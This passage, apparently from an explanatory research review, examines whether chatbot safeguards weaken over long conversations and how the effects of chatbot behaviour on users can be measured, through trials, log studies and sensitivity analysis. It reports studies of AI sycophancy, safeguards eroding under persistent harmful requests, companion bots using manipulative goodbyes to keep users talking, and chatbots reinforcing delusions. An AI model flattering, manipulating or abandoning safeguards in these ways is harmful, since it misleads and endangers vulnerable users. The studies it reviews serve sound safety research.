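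In the misleading condition, a longer conversation also contains more hints, so this decline seems to come from pressure rather than length. The improvement with empty turns also calls for caution, because DeepSeek-7B answered only 14% of the questions correctly when asked them on their own, and the earlier turns may simply have helped a weak model adjust to the task.

This result fits with the earlier study, in which 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Together, they make it unlikely that safeguards weaken a little with every turn regardless of content. But both tests were much shorter than the longest conversations Moore and colleagues collected. Neither measured declarations of love or claims of sentience, so the safeguards against those could still weaken gradually.

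### What the text is about

Content has a much clearer effect. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, but in only 1.7% after doing its own web research on political subjects. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 24.9% and 10.6%. The debates covered questions the two models already disagreed on, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of questions.

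The team also varied the amount of text. Over two to ten rounds of persuasion, most of the change in stated positions came early, while the actions that the models chose in practical tasks kept changing as the rounds went on. When models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of conservative books, longer readings generally moved them further. Progressive books moved them early or hardly at all. (The models mostly started with progressive answers, so they had more room to move the other way.)

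A longer extract from a political book contains more politics as well as more tokens, so this doesn't isolate the effect of length. None of the tasks used neutral text. Geng and colleagues came closer to isolating it in a further test, where they found the sentences most relevant to each political question, then either blacked them out or gave the model only those sentences.

Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts, and still changed 90% with the 200 most relevant sentences blacked out. Geng and colleagues conclude that the broader framing of the text matters more than specific information. But Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers after reading only the 50 most relevant sentences, so a short extract had as much effect as the full text. The results for progressive texts and for DeepSeek-V3.1 are less regular. With three texts and ten questions, each percentage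 is based on about 30 answers.

### Do lapses lead to more lapses?

A model that has flattered the user might keep doing so because its flattery is now in the prefix. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, looked for this persistence in refusals, sycophancy and false answers. For each model and question set, they built 100 conversations of 20 turns from existing test questions, ordered so that neighbouring questions were similar.

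To measure persistence, they added the probability that a behaviour continues to the probability that its absence continues. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. Subtracting 1 gives a more familiar number, which is how much likelier the behaviour is after a reply that showed it than after one that didn't:

P(behaviour | behaviour before) − P(behaviour | none before)

| Behaviour | Similar questions in a row, average of three models | Same question after different replies, Llama only |
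|---|---|---|
| Refusal (SORRY-Bench) | 57 points | 17 points |
| Refusal (Do-Not-Answer) | 59 points | 5 points |
| Sycophancy, user gives the right answer | 33 points | 20 points |
| Sycophancy, user gives a wrong answer | 14 points | 13 points |
| False answer (Natural Questions) | 13 points | 3 points |
| False answer (TriviaQA) | 12 points | 3 points |

Even a model with no memory tends to give similar answers to similar questions. It will refuse five questions in a row about explosives and make repeated mistakes when asked about a series of obscure rivers. The first column of figures seems to show that models get stuck in their habits, especially when refusing, but the pattern may come from similar questions being asked in a row.

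When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that consecutive ones were unrelated, most of the persistence disappeared. They take this to mean that changing the topic stops the earlier conversation from influencing the model. But we would expect the same result if the similarity between questions had caused much of the persistence. The same doubt applies to estimates from real logs of how much the chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones.

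The last column of the table comes from a better comparison, in which the same question comes after a reply with the behaviour in some conversations and after a reply without it in others. Most of the differences are much smaller than in the other column, though they come from one model and the other column averages three models. Some persistence remains, especially for sycophancy.

Even this isn't quite a replay. Simhi and colleagues ran the models without randomness, so an identical prefix would always have produced an identical reply. If the previous reply differed, something earlier in the conversation must have differed too, and that could also have affected the next reply. A stricter test would replace only the lapse and keep the rest of the prefix the same. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, the placeholder study described earlier, comes close, but it also lets the model rewrite its later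 replies. It therefore measures the total effect of a lapse, including its effects through those replies.

Simhi and colleagues also tested two closed models on series of similar questions. When the user gave a wrong answer, sycophancy was 5 percentage points more likely after a sycophantic reply in GPT-5 and 1 point less likely in Claude Opus 4.5. When the user was right, the differences were 23 points for GPT-5 and 40 for Claude Opus 4.5. So sycophancy showed little persistence in these models when the user was wrong, which is when it does the most harm.

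### Whole conversations and persistent users

Tests on whole conversations are more realistic, but they let several causes vary at once. *EUDAIMONIA* includes 229 real WildChat conversations of two to five turns. Sixteen models each wrote a new reply to every user message, given the real conversation up to that point. A judge model checked the replies for undesirable behaviour such as flattery or invented feelings. Grok 4.7 failed 20.1% of these checks, compared with 13.8% on the benchmark's single opening messages. GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0%, compared with 19.2%.

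This increase doesn't show that models get worse after the first turn. The researchers chose conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean and a later one wasn't, so each contains a later message that has already drawn a violation. A model also fails a check if *any* of its replies in the conversation violates it, and the paper acknowledges that this partly explains the higher rates. If Grok 4.7 had an independent 13.8% chance of failing a check with each reply, it would fail 26% of checks over two turns and 52% over five. Its actual rate is below both. (This doesn't prove that later replies are better, because the researchers also chose the opening messages for drawing violations, and replies in one conversation aren't independent.)

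Two models ranked much lower in the continued conversations than on opening messages. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th, mainly because they flattered more and used more artificially human speech. ChatGPT wrote the earlier replies in those conversations, so these Claude models may have copied its style. Replacing ChatGPT's replies with Claude's own would test this.

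Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, let each conversation develop from its first message. Research assistants at Princeton pasted a simulated user's messages into the ChatGPT website for 20 turns per conversation. The 14 opening messages covered subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and peaked near the end.

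So two models' behavior can change in opposite directions over conversations of the same length. The reasons are less clear. GPT-4o may have become worse at recognizing the danger, or it may have had less reason to repeat its suggestion of a hotline. GPT-5 may have become more careful as the conversation went on, or the simulated user may have sounded more unwell later on. Giving each model the same late message with and without the earlier turns would help separate these explanations.

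In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) found that three open-weight models became less safe as a simulated user kept pursuing a harmful request. They caution that the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies all changed together, so their results don't show that accumulated context is the sole cause. An experiment could separate the effect of repetition from that of length by keeping the number of requests fixed and varying the number of neutral turns between them.

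### What developers report

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". It gives the example of a model that points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but gives an unsafe answer after many messages. OpenAI can see far more conversations than any outside researcher, so its acknowledgement is important evidence that such failures happen, though it doesn't establish which of the four causes is responsible.

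Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI had chosen these conversations because they were likely to produce failures, so the failure rate doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, after an update, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, so we can't tell from this figure how many failures remain.

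These newer tests also measure whether a model recognizes when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. For example, a question about medicine doses becomes alarming if the user mentioned suicide an hour before. A model that answered every question exactly as it would at turn 1 would fail. It needs to let the history affect its replies more, whereas a model that repeats its own flattery needs to let the history affect them less. Both failures appear in long conversations, so a single score for "long-conversation safety" could hide an improvement in one and a decline in the other.

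OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports gains on similar tests, where usually no single message reveals the user's intent. It also says the model resists attempts to get around its safeguards better than its predecessor, including over longer conversations.

In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic published results from three kinds of test on suicide and self-harm. In the third, a newer Claude model continued real conversations in which an older Claude model had sometimes responded badly. The table gives the share of appropriate responses.

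| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn scenario | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Comparing scores down a column is misleading because each test uses different situations and standards. The multi-turn scenarios, for instance, also check whether Claude asks clarifying questions and avoids being overbearing. Comparing the three models across each row is safer. Their scores are almost equal on single messages but far apart in conversations, so testing only single messages would have missed most of the difference between them.

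Anthropic ran the same kind of continuation test for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushback, which testers sometimes found excessive. The company hadn't selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have contained little to correct. Even so, the low figures suggest that a model can do well when it starts a conversation itself, as Opus 4.5 did in Anthropic's simulated audits, and still be sycophantic when it continues a conversation begun by a more flattering model.

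Newer models don't always improve on both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns.

### What a replay can't reproduce

Simulated users make long tests practical, but they don't behave like people. In one of the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, apparently while still typing to ChatGPT. A real person might have closed the app several turns earlier. Kirgis and colleagues hadn't calibrated their simulated user against real conversations, so the timing of its escalation may be unrealistic, which matters a lot when the result is the turn at which a model responds.

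Real stored conversations avoid this problem but usually contain another model's replies. Anthropic warns that its continuation test measures recovery, not how likely Claude is to respond well from the start. Suppose an older model lapses in 20% of conversations and recovers from 40% of its lapses, while a newer one lapses in 2% and recovers from only 10%. The older model leaves 12% of its conversations uncorrected and the newer one 1.8%, yet the newer one looks much worse in a test of recovery. The stored user's messages also respond to the old model, so if the new model had replied differently at turn 3, the user might never have written the message at turn 20.

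A model's behaviour can also depend on the product it runs in. Researchers usually run replays through an API, the connection that lets software use a model directly. In the Princeton tests, GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often on ChatGPT's website as through the API. Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with another project's results from August. In August, undesirable behaviours were about ten times as common as desirable ones, and by October that ratio had roughly reversed. A replay may therefore test a different model from the one in the original conversation, even if both have the same name.

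Memory is harder still to reproduce. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats to keep one test from affecting the next, so they couldn't test ChatGPT's memory, which they suspect makes the reinforcement of delusions worse. In rare high-risk cases, ChatGPT now also carries short safety summaries from one conversation to another. OpenAI reports 39% more safe responses with GPT-5.5 Instant in its tests of suicide and self-harm cases across several conversations. A replay without the user's saved notes could make a romantic or delusional conversation look safer than it was. If the safety summary is missing, ChatGPT could look more dangerous than it was for someone who had mentioned suicide the day before.

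## What do experiments on people find, and do estimates from logs agree?

In several trials, researchers have randomly assigned people to chatbots that behave differently. Some replies made people stay longer, and others made people say they were more likely to come back. But none of these trials tests whether affection lengthens an ordinary conversation, so they can't confirm or refute the pattern in the logs. Researchers studying advertising and social media have checked observational methods more directly by comparing estimates from logs with experiments on the same behaviour.

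### Longer conversations

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* has the clearest test of whether a reply can keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six messages, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, though the neutral reply was slightly different.

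| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

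People sent about 16 times as many messages after the hint as after the neutral farewell. The paper's abstract gives the largest increase as 14 times. The hint added about three messages and 82 seconds, which made the whole conversation about 9% longer.

Many of those who wrote again did not want to stay. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had replied to a manipulative farewell, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. A log analyst who counts any further message as continued engagement would include messages such as "You can't stop me". Enjoyment didn't explain the extra messages. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain the effect of the other replies.

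A follow-up with 1,160 people also assigned the length of the earlier conversation, either 5 or 15 minutes. The hint worked equally well after both, so it doesn't seem to depend on a long acquaintance. But the result may not extend to people who have talked to a companion for months, and because the hint comes in reply to a goodbye, it can only affect people who say one.

The four-week trial that OpenAI ran with MIT provides some evidence about ordinary conversations. Researchers instructed 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive and emotionally engaging one (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Average daily use was 4.35 minutes for text, 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice.

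Comparing the two voices is more informative than comparing voice with text, because speaking and typing take different amounts of time. People used the engaging voice about 11% more than the other. However, its instructions changed both what the chatbot said and how it sounded, and the five-minute target probably made the groups more alike.

### Coming back, and intending to

Whether people return on a later day is hard to study in a trial because researchers usually pay participants to come back. The best evidence comes from companies' tests of whole models, such as the one on the mental-health app Ash. In trials that vary a particular model behaviour, researchers have mostly asked people what they intend to do.

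In Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. Half got a version that took their side, and half got one that took the opposite view. Afterwards, they rated how likely they were to use the model again for similar questions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The version that took their side scored 0.61 points higher, an increase of 13%. In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply, and the differences were 0.83 and 0.96 points.

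The paper concludes that sycophancy "drives engagement", which goes further than these results. Every live conversation had eight rounds, so sycophancy couldn't make one longer, and nobody measured whether participants came back.

The result also depends on the comparison. In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Part of the 13% may therefore come from people avoiding a chatbot that had condemned them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval.

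*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) was a longer study, which recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. They made five versions of Llama 3.1, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that sought a relationship with the user.

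After four weeks, people who had talked to the warmer versions rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who had talked to the colder ones. The effect was largest for a moderately warm version, and the warmest was less appealing. An analyst who assumed that each increase in warmth had the same effect would miss this.

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Over the same period, people grew sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this sadness rose faster with warmer versions. A test on the first day would have overestimated how much people would keep liking the warm chatbot and failed to detect their growing attachment to it.

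In a second trial by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 people had only one session with the chatbot. A month later, the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on their intention to seek AI companionship. This is a reason to be cautious about Cheng and colleagues' result, because they asked about future use straight after the conversation.

Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. The rate was highest for the moderately warm version but was also raised for the coldest, so the overall difference between warm and cold was not significant. Because sessions had a set length and participants were paid to attend, the trial can't show whether warmth prolongs conversations or brings people back unpaid.

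Even such precise control did not change warmth alone. In tests without participants, steering the model from very cold to very warm raised its sycophancy score from 37% to 89%. Those tests used slightly more extreme settings than the trial did, but people in the warm groups were probably responding to some extra flattery as well as the warmth.

A reply can do well on one measure of engagement and badly on another. People stayed in the conversation longer when the chatbot pretended to grab their arm, but those who read that reply rated their intention to quit 28 points higher than those who read a neutral one. The hint that the chatbot had more to say kept people longest and had no significant effect on their intention to quit.

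### An observational study inside a trial

Fang and colleagues assigned the chatbot's mode and the topic of conversation, but not how long people talked. Those who talked longer each day finished the four weeks lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. People chose their own talking time, so this link is as open to confounding as one from an ordinary log.

Lonely people may use chatbots more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might both use the chatbot more and end the study lonelier. They also measured "initial" dependence on the chatbot after participants had used it for a week, so that week of use could already have affected their dependence.

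One heading in the paper states that daily use "impacts" loneliness, but a more careful summary from the MIT Media Lab describes the links with heavy use as correlational, not causal.

Letting people choose how long they talked also created a problem for comparing the randomly assigned conditions. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for daily time. But the voices changed how long people talked, so the adjusted comparison is between different kinds of people.

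Suppose lonely people type to a chatbot for 6 minutes a day and everyone else for 4. Suppose also that using voice adds 2 minutes for everybody and has no effect on loneliness. Among people who use the chatbot for 6 minutes a day, all the text users are then lonely and none of the voice users are. The comparison adjusted for daily use would make voice appear to reduce loneliness, while comparing the assigned groups without adjustment would correctly show no effect. The paper's revised abstract, from October 2025, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

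Loneliness also fell on average over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the change.

To measure the effect of time, researchers would have to vary it, for example by giving randomly chosen users a daily limit. They couldn't use the assigned voice as an instrument for time unless voice affected loneliness only by changing how long people talked, which seems unlikely.

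### How far off are estimates from logs?

Facebook's advertising experiments randomly determined which users could see a campaign, so they allow a direct check on estimates from logs. The difference in outcomes between users who could see the campaign and users who couldn't gives the experimental estimate of its effect. Researchers can then ignore the users who couldn't see the ads and compare users who saw them with similar users who could have seen them but didn't, as they would have to with an ordinary log.

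In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019) checked observational estimates against experiments for 15 advertising campaigns. In half of them, the observational estimates of the increase in purchases were off by about a factor of three, even after adjusting for a lot of information about users.

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) tried using more data and better methods, with 663 advertising experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. They compared matching with double machine learning. Matching pairs groups of people with similar chances of seeing the ad, while double machine learning uses flexible models to predict both who sees the ad and who acts.

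| Outcome | Median increase in the experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better than matching, but its median estimates were still about three to five times the experimental ones.

Eckles and Bakshy (2021) had much more success in *Bias and High-Dimensional Adjustment in Observational Studies of Peer Effects*, which studied how much seeing a friend share a link on Facebook makes someone share it too. Friends have similar tastes, so they often share the same things without influencing each other. The unadjusted estimate overstated the experimental effect by 320%.

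Adjusting for demographics barely reduced the bias. Adjusting for one measure of closely related past behaviour removed 91% of it, which would leave an estimate about 29% too high. Adjusting for more than 3,700 measures of past behaviour removed over 97%, and the resulting estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's.

These studies differ too much to give a general error rate for observational research, but they suggest that having the right facts about people matters more than having many. For a chatbot, a user's age and country would probably help much less than how long she usually talks and how she has reacted to affectionate replies before.

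Chatbots should be easier to study than adverts in one respect, because a company can measure a chatbot's propensity for affection by replaying the stored input. Whether someone sees an advert depends on what other advertisers bid and when the person is online, which is hard to recreate later.

Without the full input, effects may well be harder to estimate for chatbots. A user's mood can change within minutes, and her past behaviour is no guide to how she will react the first time a chatbot says it loves her. Eckles and Bakshy warn that their success may not extend to new or rare behaviours. Outside researchers also often know far less about a chatbot's users than the Facebook researchers knew about Facebook's, and the Facebook researchers still got the wrong answer.

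There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for affectionate or sycophantic chatbots. The trials described here can't be compared with the studies of logs because they measure different outcomes.

A company could make the comparison by choosing at random between an affectionate and a neutral reply in a small share of conversations, then estimating the same effect from its ordinary logs. For a fair test, both estimates would have to cover the same kinds of users and prefixes, and the neutral replies would have to be similar in both.

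### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Without an experiment, researchers can still ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain their result. This is called sensitivity analysis. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a simple measure called the E-value. If an outcome is RR times as likely after the behaviour as without it, and RR is above 1, then

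E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A confounder could explain the whole association if, after the analyst's adjustments, it were still linked to both the behaviour and the outcome by a risk ratio of at least E each.

In the earlier example of 100 conversations at turn 12, 82% of users wrote again after an affectionate reply and 58% after a neutral one. The risk ratio is 0.82/0.58 = 1.41, which gives

E = 1.41 + √(1.41 × 0.41) ≈ 2.2

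We know what the confounder is in this example, so we can check whether it is strong enough. Loneliness is four times as common among users who received affection (80% against 20%), and lonely users are 1.8 times as likely to write again (90% against 50%). The second ratio is below 2.2, but the first is well above it and can make up the difference. For a confounder with ratios a and b, the largest risk ratio it could produce on its own is

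(a × b) / (a + b − 1) = (4 × 1.8) / (4 + 1.8 − 1) = 1.5

That is more than 1.41, so loneliness could account for the entire association, as it does here.

Whether an E-value of 2.2 is reassuring depends on how plausible a confounder that strong is. The analyst might judge this by looking at the strength of the confounders she has measured. The estimate is also subject to chance. With only 50 users in each group, the lower end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio is about 1.08, which has an E-value of only 1.4.

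The number also depends on how she describes the outcome. If she counts users who leave instead of users who write again, the figures are 42% after neutral replies and 18% after affectionate ones. The same data then give a risk ratio of 2.33 and an E-value of 4.1.

E-values measure only how robust a result is to confounding. The E-value for Moore and colleagues' ratio of 2 is 3.4, but even a high E-value can't fix their regression's reliance on the conversation's total length.

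### Looking for effects that can't exist

A negative control, a comparison in which the true effect must be zero, can also be used to look for hidden confounding. Athey and colleagues' method uses unseen replies this way. Logs without unseen replies may still contain something else the behaviour couldn't have affected, such as the user's past activity, that could be used instead.

An analyst could check whether users who received an affectionate reply tonight were more likely to have chatted last night. Suppose that in the same 100 conversations, 60% of lonely users and 30% of the others had chatted last night. Then 54% of those who received affection tonight chatted last night, compared with 36% of those who didn't. Tonight's reply can't have caused that 18-point gap, so the two groups must have differed beforehand.

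If the gap disappears when the analyst adjusts for past use, that is encouraging, but she then needs a different negative control, because the adjustment balances the current one almost automatically. A negative control also detects only confounders that affect it. For example, last night's chats would show that some users are always lonely, but not that one of them had received bad news an hour before the conversation being studied.

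### Can simulated users replace people?

Researchers can expose simulated users to any behaviour without harming anyone. Earlier experiments used them to test how models behave. To find out how a model affects people, researchers need simulated users whose responses show how real people would respond.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when this is possible. They treat the simulated response as a surrogate, a term from medicine for something like a blood test that stands in for a later outcome such as survival. The simulated users don't have to behave exactly like people, but two assumptions must hold:

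- Surrogacy: among people with the same characteristics and the same simulated response, the treatment gives no further information about what the real person does.
- Comparability: the relationship between simulated and real responses is the same in the new experiment as in the human data used to learn it.

If both hold, researchers can use data on real people to translate simulated responses into human ones. Let Y* be the simulated response, X the person's characteristics, and μ(X, Y*) the average human outcome for that combination. For a chatbot, the effect of affection is then

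effect = E[μ(X, Y*) | affectionate] − E[μ(X, Y*) | neutral]

Suppose simulated users write again 90% of the time after affection and 60% of the time after a neutral reply, a difference of 30 points. In earlier human data, real people wrote again 75% of the time when their simulated counterparts did, and 55% of the time when they didn't. The translated figures are

Affectionate: 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 73%

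Neutral: 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 67%

The estimated effect on people is therefore 6 points, a fifth of what the simulation seemed to show.

Estimates can also be too low. Persson and colleagues applied their method to the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline tests from a news site. The raw simulated responses recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers, and a flexible translation closed the gap.

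Random noise in the simulated responses can also shrink the estimated effect. If the noise varies as much as the useful part of the response, a linear translation based on one response per person halves the estimate. Averaging nine responses per person brings it back to 90% of the full effect. Averaging is easy, but it can't help if the simulated users react to the wrong things.

Persson and colleagues suggest testing surrogacy on past experiments with people. Researchers learn the translation from part of the data, then use the rest to check whether its predictions are right on average for each treatment. Failing this test counts against surrogacy, but passing it doesn't prove the method will work for a new treatment.

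Surrogacy looks doubtful for companion chatbots. Affection may keep a lonely person talking because it relieves her loneliness, but a language model playing her is not lonely. In Jeong and colleagues' test, language models also did badly at predicting when real users would leave. Comparability is hard to defend too if the human data come from conversations about headlines or homework and the new experiment is about romance.

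Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would be most useful. This applies to research on delusions, because researchers can't ethically make people ill to learn how simulated responses relate to real ones. For milder behaviour, simulated users could help researchers choose which versions of a chatbot to test on people.

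## Which safety claims and measures depend on the direction of the effect?

Some claims about harmful chatbot behaviour hold whichever way the effect runs. A company can count delusional conversations, or treat a declaration of love as a warning sign, without knowing whether affection prolongs conversations or long conversations lead to affection. But predicting what would happen if the behaviour stopped requires knowing the direction, and several recent laws are based on an assumption about it.

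### Counts and warning signs

In Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues mostly counted conversations with the potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated this potential in the rest, from none to severe. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

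A regulator can use that figure without knowing the cause, provided the labels are accurate and the sample is representative. But the figure doesn't measure actual harm. Sharma and colleagues use the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and they regard this rate as a lower bound.

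They also looked at four warning signs: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence, and vulnerability, such as a mental-health crisis. Conversations with more severe signs more often had the potential to distort something. This finding is useful even without knowing the direction of the effect, because a warning sign only has to predict that potential.

It is much weaker evidence that attachment leads to distorted beliefs. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and a long conversation has more chances to show both. Suppose every turn has a 1% chance of showing attachment and, independently, a 1% chance of showing a distorted belief, and that half of all conversations last 5 turns and half last 100. Then 59% of conversations with attachment also contain a distorted belief, compared with 21% of those without, although neither affects the other. The same model also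 rated both from the same text, so it might have given a generally alarming conversation high scores on everything.

Sharma and colleagues found that, in more than 500,000 conversations rated by users, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but they do not attribute the rise to any particular model. Personal topics also became more common, but the rates rose within those topics too, so the change of topics can't be the whole explanation. The people giving feedback may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, users have fewer to complain about, and personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback.

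One of the study's descriptive results does bear on the direction of the effect. Most groups of conversations about distorted beliefs escalated as they went on, while groups in which users handed over moral judgements or decisions mostly stayed stable. If length alone made the model behave worse, we might expect all three kinds of conversation to escalate. The study has no experiment that could settle the question, and it recommends randomised trials.

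### Claims about what would have happened otherwise

Moore and colleagues make a causal claim, that the behaviour keeps people talking, when they conclude that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations. Claiming that removing the behaviour would shorten conversations also requires specifying what the chatbot would write instead. California's lawmakers made a similar causal claim about reliance. *A Victory for Children*, a California Senate press release on the state's new chatbot law, lists emotionally manipulative replies that "tend to foster reliance" among the things companies must try to prevent.

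A different claim is that long use causes harm, as in Fang and colleagues' heading that daily use "impacts" loneliness. Evidence that a reply prolongs a conversation doesn't support this claim, because the extra time may do no damage. In the experiment on goodbyes, for example, the most effective message added 82 seconds.

The accusation that a company trained its chatbot for engagement needs evidence about the training, because a model trained only to be helpful might keep lonely people talking longer than one trained for engagement. Stanford HAI states that AI "has been programmed to please and to validate", but the logs of 19 people can't show how OpenAI trained its models. Meta's account of its AI characters is better evidence, because it describes the company testing successive versions for engagement.

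Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model, which scores replies during training so that the chatbot learns to produce the kind that scores well, favours bad replies. They made 360 artificial conversations designed to draw out such replies, such as a confident verdict on the user's partner, and had Claude write 32 replies to each. A preference model then chose the best from larger and larger sets of these replies. If it favoured the bad ones, it should have chosen them more often as the sets grew, but their share hardly changed. This preference model therefore did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour, whereas real users gave such conversations more approval than average.

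Causal claims about one person are even harder to support. California named its new law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that he died "after interacting with ChatGPT", which gives only the order of events. In their press release, the lawmakers hope that no child will again die "as the result of a chatbot", which is a claim about cause.

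Average effects can't settle such a case. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 patients stop taking their medication each month without a chatbot and 3 in 1,000 do with one. If the chatbot never persuades anyone to stay on medication, a third of the users who stopped did so because of it, but the average doesn't show which ones. An average effect of zero wouldn't rule out harm either, since the chatbot might persuade one patient to stop and another to continue.

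For a single person, the transcript and the dates matter more. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier bill quotes a woman whose sister had kept her schizophrenia under control for years. The sister began using ChatGPT heavily, said it had told her she wasn't schizophrenic, and stopped her medication. A log could show whether ChatGPT wrote that, and whether it did so before she stopped. But the heavy use might have been an early symptom of a relapse, so a lawyer would also want to know how she was in the weeks before the heavy use began.

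Court cases can combine several of these claims. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. The first allegation is true only if the chatbot caused the harm to children. The second may depend more on what the chatbot told people than on how long they used it.

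### What the rules assume

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The rule applies to "continuing" interactions but doesn't define "continuing", so companies, like analysts, have to decide where a conversation ends.

New York's rule, *§ 1702. Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), also covers adults. It requires a notice at the start of an interaction and every three hours after, but the notice only has to tell users they aren't communicating with a human. The state's announcement, in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists the requirement under the heading "Interrupt extended use". According to BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require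 disclaimers* (2025), the lawmaker Alex Bores argued that the interruption would disrupt a growing emotional attachment.

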